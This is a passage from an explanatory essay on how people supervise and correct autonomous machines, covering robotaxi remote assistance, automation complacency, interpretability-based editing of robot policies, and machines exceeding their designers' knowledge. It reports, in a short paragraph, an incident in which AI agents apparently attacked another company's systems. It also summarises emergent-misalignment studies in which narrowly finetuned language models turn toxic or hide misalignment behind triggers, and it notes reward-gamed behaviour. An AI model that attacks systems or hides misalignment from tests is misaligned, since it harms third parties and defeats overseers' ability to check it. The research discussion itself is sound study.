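The operator could still control the car, as the wheel and brake pedal responded normally. There was also enough time at first. At 44 mph a car covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs roughly 57 metres to stop. Those assumptions are ordinary for a dry road, though a person may not see someone in the dark as early as radar does. The Safety Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or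 reduce its force. This operator looked up so late that the car was about 20 metres from Herzberg, which left too little time because she had to notice, understand and respond within a second. The alert came too late to help, when the car was less than four metres away.

A fast takeover can be dangerous too. The ICRC cites a pilot who switches from autopilot to manual control without knowing the current state of the aircraft. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and an emergency stop on a busy motorway may cause the accident it was meant to prevent. The ICRC therefore recommends built-in fail-safes where human intervention is neither possible nor safe. A fail-safe also has to suit the surroundings. For example, the table-clearing robot can safely freeze unless it is leaning on a glass.

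### Why people watch reliable machines badly

The Safety Board described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a system less closely as they come to trust it. Experimental psychologists had known for decades that watching for rare events is difficult. In tests that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move in regular steps and pressed a key when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three.

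Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, tested how well people monitor an automated system, which Mackworth's test did not include. In a flight simulation, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while the system looked after the engine gauges. They had to catch any malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the system dealt with a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%, and for others it alternated between these two rates. Participants with constant automation caught 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose automation varied. People monitored the gauges well when they had no other task. The study was small, and its automation failed much more often than would be acceptable in a commercial product. Still, the result suggests that people stop checking a machine that behaves consistently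 when they have other things to do.

Keeping a driver's eyes on the road only partly solves the problem. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then headed for a stationary vehicle or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. They had noticed it but apparently misunderstood the car's limits and expected it to deal with the obstacle.

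Giving people some of the work back seems to help more. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) returned the gauge task to participants for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. Afterward, these participants caught more of the automation's failures than people who had only monitored. A supervisor of warehouse robots might similarly pick some parcels by remote control each hour, whether or not a robot needed help. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person in its test cars and added a system that monitored the operator in real time. But paying a second observer uses up much of the money that automation was supposed to save.

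### How many robots one person can oversee

Most businesses want to put one person in charge of many robots, not two in charge of one. *Autonomy* defines a robot's neglect tolerance as the time for which people can leave it alone. Robotics researchers use this quantity to calculate fan-out, the number of robots that one person can oversee. In the form that Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues published in 2005, it is

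FO = NT/IT + 1,

where NT is the neglect time and IT is the time that each interaction takes. If a robot works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, FO = 9/1 + 1 = 10. While the first robot works, the operator can attend to nine others in turn, and she gets back to the first just as its 9 minutes run out. The extra 1 in the formula stands for the first robot itself.

This schedule leaves the operator no spare time, and it works only if every robot needs her exactly on its turn. Suppose instead that each robot works for 9 minutes on average but may need help at any moment, and that helping takes 1 minute on average. If both times vary randomly in the way that queueing theory usually assumes (exponentially), the share of time in which the operator has nothing to do is

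P₀ = 1 / Σₖ [N!/(N − k)!](IT/NT)ᵏ,

where N is the number of robots and *k* runs from 0 to N. The average wait before she turns to a robot is N·IT/(1 − P₀) − NT − IT.

| Robots per operator | Operator busy | Requests that find her busy | Average wait | Time each robot spends working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 6 seconds | 89% |
| 5 | 48% | 39% | 31 seconds | 86% |
| 10 | 83% | 78% | 2 minutes | 75% |

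With ten robots, the operator is idle for a sixth of her shift, yet more than three-quarters of requests have to wait. Even with only two robots, one request in ten waits for about a minute. The average wait of 6 seconds hides this delay because the other nine requests get attention immediately. A minute's wait hardly matters when a robot is holding a plate above the sink, but a car that needed someone to take over within five seconds could not share its supervisor with even one other car.

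The fan-out formula therefore gives an upper limit that applies when robots can wait safely. Pooling operators, so that each request goes to whoever is free, shortens the queue considerably. But pooling helps only when robots get into difficulty independently, and a traffic-light failure, for example, affects many cars at once. The trade site Electrek reports such a surge in requests on 20 December 2025, when Waymo's remote team could not keep up with its cars. Waymo acknowledged this as a failure of resourcing.

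### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Driverless vehicles get round some of these limits by having the remote person respond to requests instead of watching for hazards. The car's software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, often after stopping, and the person confirms a plan or suggests a path. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that staff at the driverless-truck company Aurora can only advise, and that a truck follows advice only if it can do so safely. The other six companies make similar claims, with one important exception at Tesla. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) compares the companies' letters and adds figures for delays that some of them supplied later.

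| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a choice | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 |
| Tesla | Advise, nudge the car, and drive it at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not given |
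| Waymo | Advise; move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph (never used outside training) | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | At worst 333 |

Markey's office treats the differences in delay as a serious safety risk. It cites research finding that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. Waymo says in its letter that a whole exchange, including the time the assistant needs to look and respond, takes "a matter of seconds". At 30 mph, a car covers 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds and 67 metres in five seconds. If a moving car had to wait for advice before it could avoid something, the assistant's thinking time would matter much more than the network delay. Safety depends on whether the software can keep driving or stop by itself while it waits, as all seven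 companies say theirs can.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, which would show how much help their vehicles need. Waymo did reveal that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for over 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles each. It also reported more than 400,000 paid trips a week. Seventy assistants working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, so there are about 34 trips for each hour of an assistant's time. If an exchange took 30 seconds, that staffing could cover anything from almost no requests to about 3.5 per trip, so the number of staff is a poor measure of how independent the cars are. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) describes plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, Waymo would then need about 470 assistants on duty, although it says that requests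 per mile are falling.

Motional published a trend, but it is easy to misread. In 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and now about 6% do. These are shares of the interactions, so they show that the cars have become better at one kind of problem without showing how many requests remain. (Motional can also use the paths that its staff have reviewed as training data, which turns advice into indirect intervention.)

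Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility requires a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Judging by research on vigilance, the shorter stints are probably better, although answering requests is less monotonous than watching for a pointer to jump, the task in some of those experiments.

A more basic weakness of assistance on request is that the machine must detect when it needs help. The software in Tempe tracked an object for more than five seconds but did not alert the operator until 0.2 seconds before impact. A remote assistant would not have been alerted any sooner. Remote assistants can help only with situations that the software classifies as doubtful, so they cannot correct the mistakes it makes confidently.

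A remote assistant can also introduce errors. Markey's office describes a National Transportation Safety Board investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Waymo's software is supposed to reject unsafe suggestions, but it did not reject this one. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it is evidence against the idea that advice is harmless because the car always makes the final decision.

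### When supervision is impossible

Better staffing, design or attention could have improved supervision in these examples, but Matthias argues that people cannot supervise some machines, even in principle. One reason is that the machine may have more information than its supervisor. If a controller combines readings from thousands of sensors, a person who overrides it is acting on less information and may make things worse. She may even depend on the same machine to find out what is happening.

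His other reason is speed, because some machines act before a person could decide what to do. The ICRC mentions air defence systems that have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them. Designers can slow the machine or require approval for each action, which moves it down Sheridan's scale. This restores control but gives up the speed people wanted from the machine, and an air defence system that waits for approval may not stop a missile. Designers have a weaker answer to the argument from knowledge. They can summarise the readings for the supervisor, but a person or a program has to choose what to leave out.

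Matthias also points out that software agents, programs that act on computer networks on someone's behalf, often operate where their makers cannot observe them. A maker may learn of a mistake only from its consequences, when it is too late to stop it. She can then control the agent only indirectly, by changing its program to affect what it does next. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an attack that OpenAI's own agents probably carried out between 11 and 13 July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents only on 20 July, a week after it had ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

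## What can designers still change when they no longer write the rules?

A maker who learns of a mistake too late to stop it can still change the machine to prevent a repeat. If people wrote the machine's rules, she can find the faulty rule and edit it. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argues that newer ways of programming have gradually removed this ability and turned the coder into a "creator of software organisms". The losses he lists are real, but he treats several different abilities as one, and designers keep some of them through nearly every step he describes.

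### From coder to creator

Matthias starts with the procedural program, a list of commands that the computer carries out in the order someone wrote them. The programmer still has full control, because she can inspect the machine's memory at any moment to see exactly what the program contains, and can add, remove or replace a single statement. Matthias says that errors are always hers and that she can always identify, isolate and fix them. This claim is too strong, since people also wrote the one-second delay in Uber's test car, and it was still there on the night of the crash.

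An expert system stores facts and if-then rules, for example about faults in motors, and a search program works out what follows from them. The programmer loses control over the order in which the machine uses her rules, and she may not know how the search reached its answer. Matthias doesn't think this matters much, because she can still read and correct every fact and rule.

With a neural network, the designer also loses the ability to read what the system has learned. That knowledge is spread over the network's parameters θ, and no single number in θ means that glasses are fragile. She can feed in test patterns and observe the outputs, but according to Matthias she can't inspect the information inside the network. He considers it even more important that she can't see what information is missing. She still chooses the network's structure and what its inputs and outputs represent.

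The next step is reinforcement learning in operation, where the machine continues to train while it is in use. Its behavior may change after the programmer tests it, so she can't fully check the network even from the outside. She also has to allow errors, because the machine learns by trial and error.

Matthias illustrates this with a group of 16 lifts in a 90-floor office tower. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the lifts should learn to wait there when idle, and afterwards to stop doing so. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer can point out that the lifts have adjusted their own parameters since it installed them. It may even have a proof that the average waiting time approaches the minimum in the long run, but that does not rule out one very long wait. Matthias concludes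 that the manufacturer could not have predicted or averted what happened.

In genetic programming, the designer no longer writes the code. Matthias compares it with the simpler genetic algorithm, which might evolve routes through a maze, written as strings of "left" and "right". The designer of a genetic algorithm still chooses the symbols and what each one means. Genetic programming evolves a program instead, so there is a layer of machine-written code between the designer and the product.

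Finally, the designer of a mobile agent loses the spatial link to her product, whether it moves through a computer network or the physical world. Matthias says that over the whole sequence, the designer's influence shrinks and the influence of the surroundings grows to the same degree.

### Six powers instead of one

The lift manufacturer could have prevented the half-hour wait even though it could no longer predict how the lifts would behave. A rule that sends the next free lift to any call older than three minutes would have been enough, and writing it does not require understanding the lifts' learned parameters. The rule might make average waits slightly longer. Matthias assumes that a manufacturer that loses the ability to predict such behaviour also loses the ability to prevent it.

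A designer may still have some or all of six powers over a machine whose rules she did not write. Inspecting the machine means reading and understanding what it has stored, and predicting it means working out beforehand what it will do. Correcting a fault means changing one response without changing the others. Retraining means running the learning process again with different data, rewards or conditions. Limiting the machine from outside means blocking certain outputs whatever the program or policy computes, and withdrawing it means stopping it or going back to an earlier version.

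| | Inspect | Predict | Correct one fault | Retrain | Limit from outside | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Procedural program** | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| **Expert system** | Yes | By running it | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| **Neural network, frozen** | In part | By running it | Unreliably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Reinforcement learning in operation** | In part, and not for long | Until the next update | Unreliably, and it may not last | Yes | Yes | Yes |
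| **Genetic programming** | With difficulty | By running it | Sometimes | Yes, by evolving again | Yes | Yes |
| **Mobile agent** | If she has a copy | Less well, as its surroundings are unknown | If she can reach it | If she can reach it | If she built the limit in before release | Perhaps not |

"By running it" means giving a copy of the machine a particular input and seeing what it does, which tells the designer about that input only. With a short procedural program, she can reason from the rules to a whole class of cases, though she will miss some cases in a long one. If she corrects a rule in an expert system, other conclusions may change too, but she can trace which ones depend on that rule.

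Matthias ranks genetic programming beyond neural networks, but it has one advantage for the designer, since it produces code that she can edit directly. Evolved code may be so tangled that reading it helps very little, which is why the table entry is "with difficulty".

External limits work for almost every machine because they act on its output. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping and then runs into a small child. A manufacturer that never thought of galloping could still have capped the dog's speed. But a cap only helps against harms that somebody has anticipated and a sensor can detect. It may also block something useful. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, give the example of a personalised healthcare system that is not allowed to recommend exercise above a set threshold,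 even when exceeding it would be safer for a particular patient.

Matthias argues that society can't do without learning machines, since tasks such as traffic control are too complicated for simple, verifiable programs. This is a reason not to withdraw the machines, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost the power to do so. Only the mobile agent may be out of reach, because of its distance rather than its learning. A program that indexes web pages could follow a fixed script and still be hard to recall, so Matthias's steps don't form a single scale.

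Designers can also undo one of the steps by freezing the policy before use. This restores the separation between training and use, and a fault that occurs with a given input will occur again when they repeat the input. Many current robots, including Physical Intelligence's arms, don't learn while they work, although Matthias expected that practically useful machines would have to.

A frozen policy can still respond to some changes in traffic. If the inputs to the lift policy include the number of recent calls from each floor, it can still send idle lifts to the conference, provided its training included similar traffic. If the traffic is unlike anything in its training, the policy may keep making the same bad choice until someone retrains it.

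### Causal control and knowledge

Porter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control that designers lose, though they admit that the line between them is hard to draw. Causal control is control over what the system can do, and epistemic control is an understanding of how it does it. For example, a designer has causal control if she can give a car the ability to overtake, and epistemic control if she knows how the car will use that ability. A simple way to separate the two is to ask whether a designer's change would affect the machine's behaviour, and then whether she could predict the effect.

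Designers can often influence what a system does without being able to predict it case by case. Matthias describes a neural network that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images. Its designers set it to report cancer in doubtful cases, because a false alarm is less dangerous than a missed tumour. They can't predict which patients it will get wrong, but they have chosen which kind of mistake it will mostly make. By contrast, an operator on Earth who sees a Mars vehicle rolling towards a hole can predict what will happen but can't stop it in time, because her signal takes 20 minutes to arrive.

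Still, a designer who doesn't understand a fault may change the wrong thing. Porter and colleagues point out that once a system learns from real-world data, it is hard to tell a design error from a learning error. Suppose that one family's table-clearing robot, which learns in operation, starts to break crystal. If the learning algorithm generalizes too readily from a few examples, every robot of that model needs new software. If the family has taught the robot to hurry, only theirs needs retraining. The makers could run the current policy and the factory version on the same recorded scenes. If only the current one squeezes too hard, the robot learned to do so in the house. The makers would still have to decide whether a well-designed algorithm should have prevented the robot from learning this.

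### Reading and editing a learned policy

When Matthias called neural networks black boxes, nobody could read much from θ. Interpretability researchers now try to find out what the numbers inside a trained network represent, and in the last two years they have turned to robots. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked with models of the same type as Physical Intelligence's. In each layer of such a model, one component computes

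FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ,

where x is the input to that component, the vectors wᵢ are fixed after training, and the strengths fᵢ(x) depend on the input. Many of the wᵢ turn out to lie close to groups of related words in the model's vocabulary. The researchers picked a group close to words such as "slow" and replaced fᵢ(x) with a constant for each vector in the group while the model ran. They didn't retrain anything.

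In simulation, vectors close to "fast" moved the arm about 28% further on average than vectors close to "slow", although the effect ranged from negligible to large. On a real arm, the "low" vectors produced the lowest paths and had more effect than adding "low" to the instruction. The "high" and "fast" vectors made little difference. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered model's actions, so the "slow" result concerns movements that the steered model proposed but the arm never made. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of vectors may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

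Later work has made such edits more reliable in some cases. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), researchers told a robot to put one object in a basket and changed two or three internal features tied to the object's name. The robot went for the object the researchers had chosen instead in all 60 trials and got it into the basket in 93% of them.

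Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, went further in checking what features mean. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the policy's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They named features from a fixed list, using names such as "gripper closing next", and accepted a name only if it was right at least 90% of the time when the feature was active in new runs. For 12 of 14 kinds of movement in the OpenVLA model, forcing one feature to a high value raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%.

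In another model, π0.5, the same edit had the opposite effect. Increasing a feature that normally accompanies movement in one direction cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. An engineer trying to steer the gripper away from the candlestick with this edit would have sent it towards the candlestick. Ahmed and colleagues tested these edits only in simulation.

They also used the named features as an alarm. In simulation, it caught 99% of π0.5's failures and went off in 3% of successful runs. This partly answers Matthias's complaint that nobody can see what a network doesn't contain, because the alarm can show that the policy never registered a bowl as grasped, but only for things on the researchers' list. With OpenVLA, the written diagnoses named the right type of failure in just 15 of 48 cases, so designers may know that something is wrong inside the policy without knowing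 what to fix.

A policy may also contain information that has no influence on what the robot does, so finding an instruction inside the network does not show that the robot is obeying it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used a model's later layers to identify the type of instruction it had received, with over 99% accuracy. Yet the models largely ignored the instruction when the scene made the task obvious. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 runs.

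Their main experiment shows what π0.5 relies on instead. They recorded its internal activity during one task, then copied it into the part of the network that generates movements while the robot was supposed to be doing another task. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated runs, the arm followed the path of the copied task. On a real arm, they then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed on nothing, or on the wrong block if one was there. The copied activity evidently encoded a location rather than an object. A designer might respond by collecting demonstrations with the objects in more varied positions.

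Removing single features was a poor way to change behaviour. In 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task that Grant and colleagues tested, removing one feature had no effect, probably because the network stores the same information in several places. But in most layers of two of the models, at least 40% of removals lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. An engineer who tries to remove one bad habit this way may well change nothing or ruin the policy, which is why the table includes the word "unreliably".

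### Three ways to stop a robot breaking wine glasses

Suppose that the table-clearing robot breaks too many wine glasses. How its makers fix this depends on how it learned. (The amounts are again illustrative.)

If the robot follows a script, an engineer can find the rule that closes the gripper on glasses with 12 newtons of force and add a rule that uses 4 newtons for glasses with a stem. The robot treats everything else as before, and she can search the program for other uses of the same number. The repair can still fail if the camera software mistakes a wine glass for a tumbler, especially if that software is itself a neural network.

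A robot that learned by imitation has no such rule. Of the 200 demonstrations, 30 include a wine glass. The demonstrator took it by the stem in 18 of these and by the rim in 12, and she never broke one because she could feel how hard she was pressing. A policy trained on recorded actions reproduces such proportions where the situations look alike, so the robot takes about 40% of wine glasses by the rim. If it breaks half of those, it breaks one wine glass in five. After 20 more demonstrations with the stem, 12 of 50 examples still show the rim, and the robot still breaks about 12% of wine glasses. Excluding the 12 rim grips from training is more effective. Each grip takes 50 actions, so together they make up 600 of the 60,000 recorded actions, or 1%.

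The engineer can find 12 bad grips in 100 minutes of recordings by watching them. Nobody can watch thousands of hours, but it may be possible to search them using an internal feature. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* describes a feature that becomes active when a robot recovers from a failed grasp. The researchers used it to find these recoveries in a large collection of demonstrations. They then trained a policy that did not learn from the actions at those moments, which made up 1.38% of the training tokens. To test the policy, they closed its gripper by hand and measured how long it took to reopen.

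| Training data left out | Mean time to reopen the gripper | Success in 20 ordinary trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 seconds | 90% |
| Chosen at random | 4.3 seconds | 100% |
| Chosen by a simpler statistical method | 5.0 seconds | 65% |
| Chosen by the internal feature | 12.9 seconds | 100% |

The paper's text gives different times, 1.9 seconds for the policy trained on all the data and 14.3 seconds for the one trained on the data left after the feature-based selection, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The abstract also describes the behaviour as removed, but the robot did still reopen its gripper eventually. Even so, a very small part of the data had a large influence on one behaviour. The choice of data mattered as much as the amount, since the simpler method left out just as many frames but changed the behaviour much less and made the robot worse at its task.

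Deleting the rim grips may also have a side effect in the dining room. All the robot's responses depend on the same θ, so a policy that has learned to reach for stems may start to reach for the candlestick. The engineer can find out whether this happens only by testing the robot.

If the robot learned from a reward of plus one for a delivered dish and minus ten for a breakage, its behaviour may be correct by the standard its makers set. With these scores, carrying a glass is worthwhile if the robot breaks that kind less than one time in 11, so a robot that breaks one wine glass in 15 should keep carrying them. Raising the penalty to 20 moves the limit to one in 21. The robot then scores better by leaving wine glasses alone, so it stops breaking them but also stops clearing them.

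The makers want a gentler grip that breaks perhaps one glass in 100. It would score 0.79 under the new penalty, but it would have scored 0.89 under the old one, so the old penalty already favoured this grip and the robot hadn't found it. A few demonstrations would probably help more than a harsher penalty. The harsher penalty would also affect other dishes. If the robot breaks one soup plate in 18, carrying soup plates gained it points under the old penalty but loses it points under the new one, so it leaves them on the table as well. To learn any of this from real practice, the robot has to break things. If it breaks one wine glass in 15, it will break about 20 in 300 attempts.

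In all three cases the makers could instead cap the grip force at 4 newtons without retraining the robot, but it would then drop the stoneware.

### What else retraining changes

Experiments with language models suggest that narrow retraining can affect behaviour with no obvious connection to the training data, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original study, in which Betley and colleagues further trained models that had already learned to behave acceptably, using answers containing code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise problematic answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

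Two control experiments by Betley and colleagues help narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't go wrong in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code with an educational purpose, so neither the extra training alone nor the security holes alone can explain it. The motive that the examples imply for writing such code seems to matter.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three models, each trained narrowly on medicine, finance or sports. Researchers asked each model 168 questions from outside its training subject, eight times each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. Most answers were still acceptable, so somebody who asked only a few questions could have missed the problem.

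Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also cites evidence that the rate changes substantially when different judges score the same answers.

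*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is the most sceptical. Its authors did produce misalignment with narrow training, and at first a handful of good examples seemed to cure it at once. They later traced most of this quick cure to the length of the answers in their data. When they evened out the lengths, the models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned. The authors therefore doubt that the effect reflects a deep change in the model. But this is hardly reassuring for a designer who wants precise control, since few people would think of an example's length as an instruction.

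Designers still have partial remedies. The models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases while preserving over 90% of task performance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule and found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow data equally well and behaved better in general. The two results are compatible if early stopping works by sacrificing a little performance on the narrow task. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a test of three remedies already in use. They reduced misalignment but also made some of it depend on triggers, so that it reappeared in certain contexts, including harmless ones. A repaired model can therefore pass a test that doesn't include the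 trigger.

All these experiments used language models, so they don't establish that a robot would turn hostile after a lesson about wine glasses. They do show that a designer can strongly affect a model without knowing how it will change. Retraining less of the network might help. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method for robots that identifies the attention heads (components that select which inputs to combine) relevant to a task and then trains only those.

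### When control moves to data, rewards and surroundings

Matthias says the programmer hands over part of her control to the environment. One can reply that designers choose much of this environment, since they select demonstrations, write rewards, build practice rooms and decide when learning stops. Physical Intelligence got its robot to fold T-shirts with the collar facing up by changing what counted as a success. On this view, humans still have control, but they exercise it through these choices instead of by writing the rules.

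The reply is right about a robot that its makers train on their own data and freeze before sale, but it is weaker when other people have chosen the data. Häon and colleagues recorded 75 demonstrations for one task and 120 for the other, but they started from an existing model, shaped by text, images and robot recordings that other organisations had picked. If a fault comes from that earlier data, the people who adapt the model to their own robot arm can train against it but can't remove its source. When a robot keeps learning in operation, users supply data too, often without meaning to. Porter and colleagues suggest that engineers and users share a duty to give a learning system exemplary data, but a family that shouts at its robot to hurry up before guests arrive is unlikely to think of this as training.

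If a robot learned the rim grip from its own practice, its designers can't correct the grip by deleting 12 bad demonstrations, because the robot learned it from a reward and many attempts. They can change the reward, but as the soup plates show, the reward affects how the robot handles everything it carries.

Designers who control a robot through its training data also need a way to install the new policy on it. OpenVLA's parameters are public, so anybody can keep a copy. If its developers found a dangerous behavior, they could try to correct it by retraining their own version, but the copies on other people's robots would stay the same until the owners chose to replace them.

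## In what senses can a machine act beyond its designers' knowledge?

Even designers who choose all of a machine's data, rewards and surroundings often fail to foresee what it will do. People have argued since the nineteenth century about what follows from this. The question is difficult partly because a machine can go beyond its designers' knowledge in at least five senses, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

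| Sense | Definition | Case |
|---|---|---|
| **Unforeseen act** | The designer did not expect what the machine did on a particular occasion | A six-legged robot that walked without using its feet |
| **Unstated rule** | The designer cannot say what rule the machine follows | A chess program whose developers could not explain its moves |
| **Later facts** | The machine acts on facts it gathered after leaving the designer | A Mars vehicle that remembers the ground it has crossed |
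| **Greater skill** | The machine does the task better than the designer | A draughts program that outplayed its author |
| **Unverified result** | The designer cannot tell whether the result is right | Mathematical arguments that nobody has checked |

### How the five senses come apart

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015) wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage to its legs. In *Robots That Can Adapt like Animals*, they first used a search program to collect thousands of gaits in simulation. They described each gait by the share of time each foot spent on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations for the six feet. The program made small random changes to the 36 numbers that set the leg movements, simulated the resulting gait, and kept it if it was the fastest so far for its combination.

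In one combination, all six of the simulated robot's feet touched the ground 0% of the time. The researchers assumed the search would find no gait that fit, since a robot that never puts a foot down presumably isn't walking. But the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, 2020).

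The researchers had chosen everything that led to this gait, including the simulator, the score and the measure of foot contact. Anyone who had considered the robot's elbows could have predicted it. A robot can also act in unforeseen ways without learning. If a scripted robot chose its direction by rolling a die, its programmer could state the whole rule and still not know which way it would turn.

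A designer may know everything a machine does without knowing the unstated rule behind its actions. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules of the game. Its developers could replay any game and see every move it had made, but they could not learn from this why it had given up a pawn for no visible return.

The classic case of a machine acting on facts that arose after it was designed is Matthias's imaginary Mars vehicle. Because of the signal delay, it plans its own route to a target. It stores images of the ground it crosses and how difficult each crossing was, then uses these records to estimate the difficulty of similar ground. Suppose that it has crossed smooth grey sand several times without trouble, and then takes a short cut over smooth grey sand that hides a hole. The designers may know exactly how it compares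 images, but they did not have the record of those earlier crossings, which did not exist when they built it.

Every machine with a sensor acts on facts its designers did not have, as a lift does when somebody presses a button. The Mars vehicle goes further because the facts it has stored change how it responds to what it sees next. Two identical vehicles that have crossed different ground may choose different routes from the same spot. The real six-legged robot also learned from experience after its designers had finished. When it was damaged, it tried a gait from its collection, measured the speed, and revised its estimates for similar gaits. It repeated this until it found a gait at least 90% as fast as the best speed it expected from any other. This usually took less than two minutes, without the robot ever working out which leg was broken.

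A machine that is more skilled than its designer is often harmless, as a pocket calculator is. Greater skill matters for indirect control because an expert who corrects a learner's actions one by one, as in DAgger, has to know better actions. A designer who plays worse than her machine can no longer teach it this way, but she can still improve it if she has another measure of its performance, such as the result of a game. When the result is unverified, she lacks that measure too. The raters who watched a simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object were in a worse position still, because they believed they could tell whether it had succeeded.

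### Lovelace's engine and Turing's surprises

The argument started in the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unbuilt design for a mechanical computer. A century later, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed her account, quoting her remark that the engine has "no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

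Lovelace makes one claim here about where new ideas come from and another about knowledge. If a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do, it cannot follow a rule that its designers are unable to state. Turing agrees with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she was describing the machines of her time and had not ruled out others that learn. He adds that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any later digital machine that did think for itself.

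Turing then takes up a different objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He replies that machines surprise him very often, because he calculates in a hurry, assumes that the voltage in one place is the same as in another, and has forgotten the assumption by the time he sees the result. This proves that machines do things people didn't foresee, but the same machine would have surprised a more careful engineer less often.

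His stronger reply is that the objection falsely assumes that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. If that were true, a programmer who knew her program would know everything it was going to do. People don't think like this, so a machine that only works out consequences can still produce results its programmer didn't know.

Elsewhere in the paper, Turing mentions a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. When given a sixteen-digit number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Listing all the answers would be impractical, since there are about 10¹⁶ possible numbers and at two seconds each the list would take more than 600 million years. But the challenge is for an observer who hasn't seen the program, and Turing could have worked out any reply by following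 his own instructions. The designer of a large neural network is somewhere between that observer and Turing, since she has every number in θ but can usually learn the network's reply only by running it.

Turing responds most directly to Lovelace's own words when he discusses learning machines. He proposes programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. The teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", he writes, but may be able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Such a machine could follow a rule that nobody had stated, which directly contradicts the idea that people must know how to order whatever a machine does. Turing says much less about origination. He asks how anyone can be certain that his own original work did not grow from a seed that teaching had planted in him. This puts people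 and machines in the same position but does not define originality.

### Wiener, Samuel and the draughts program

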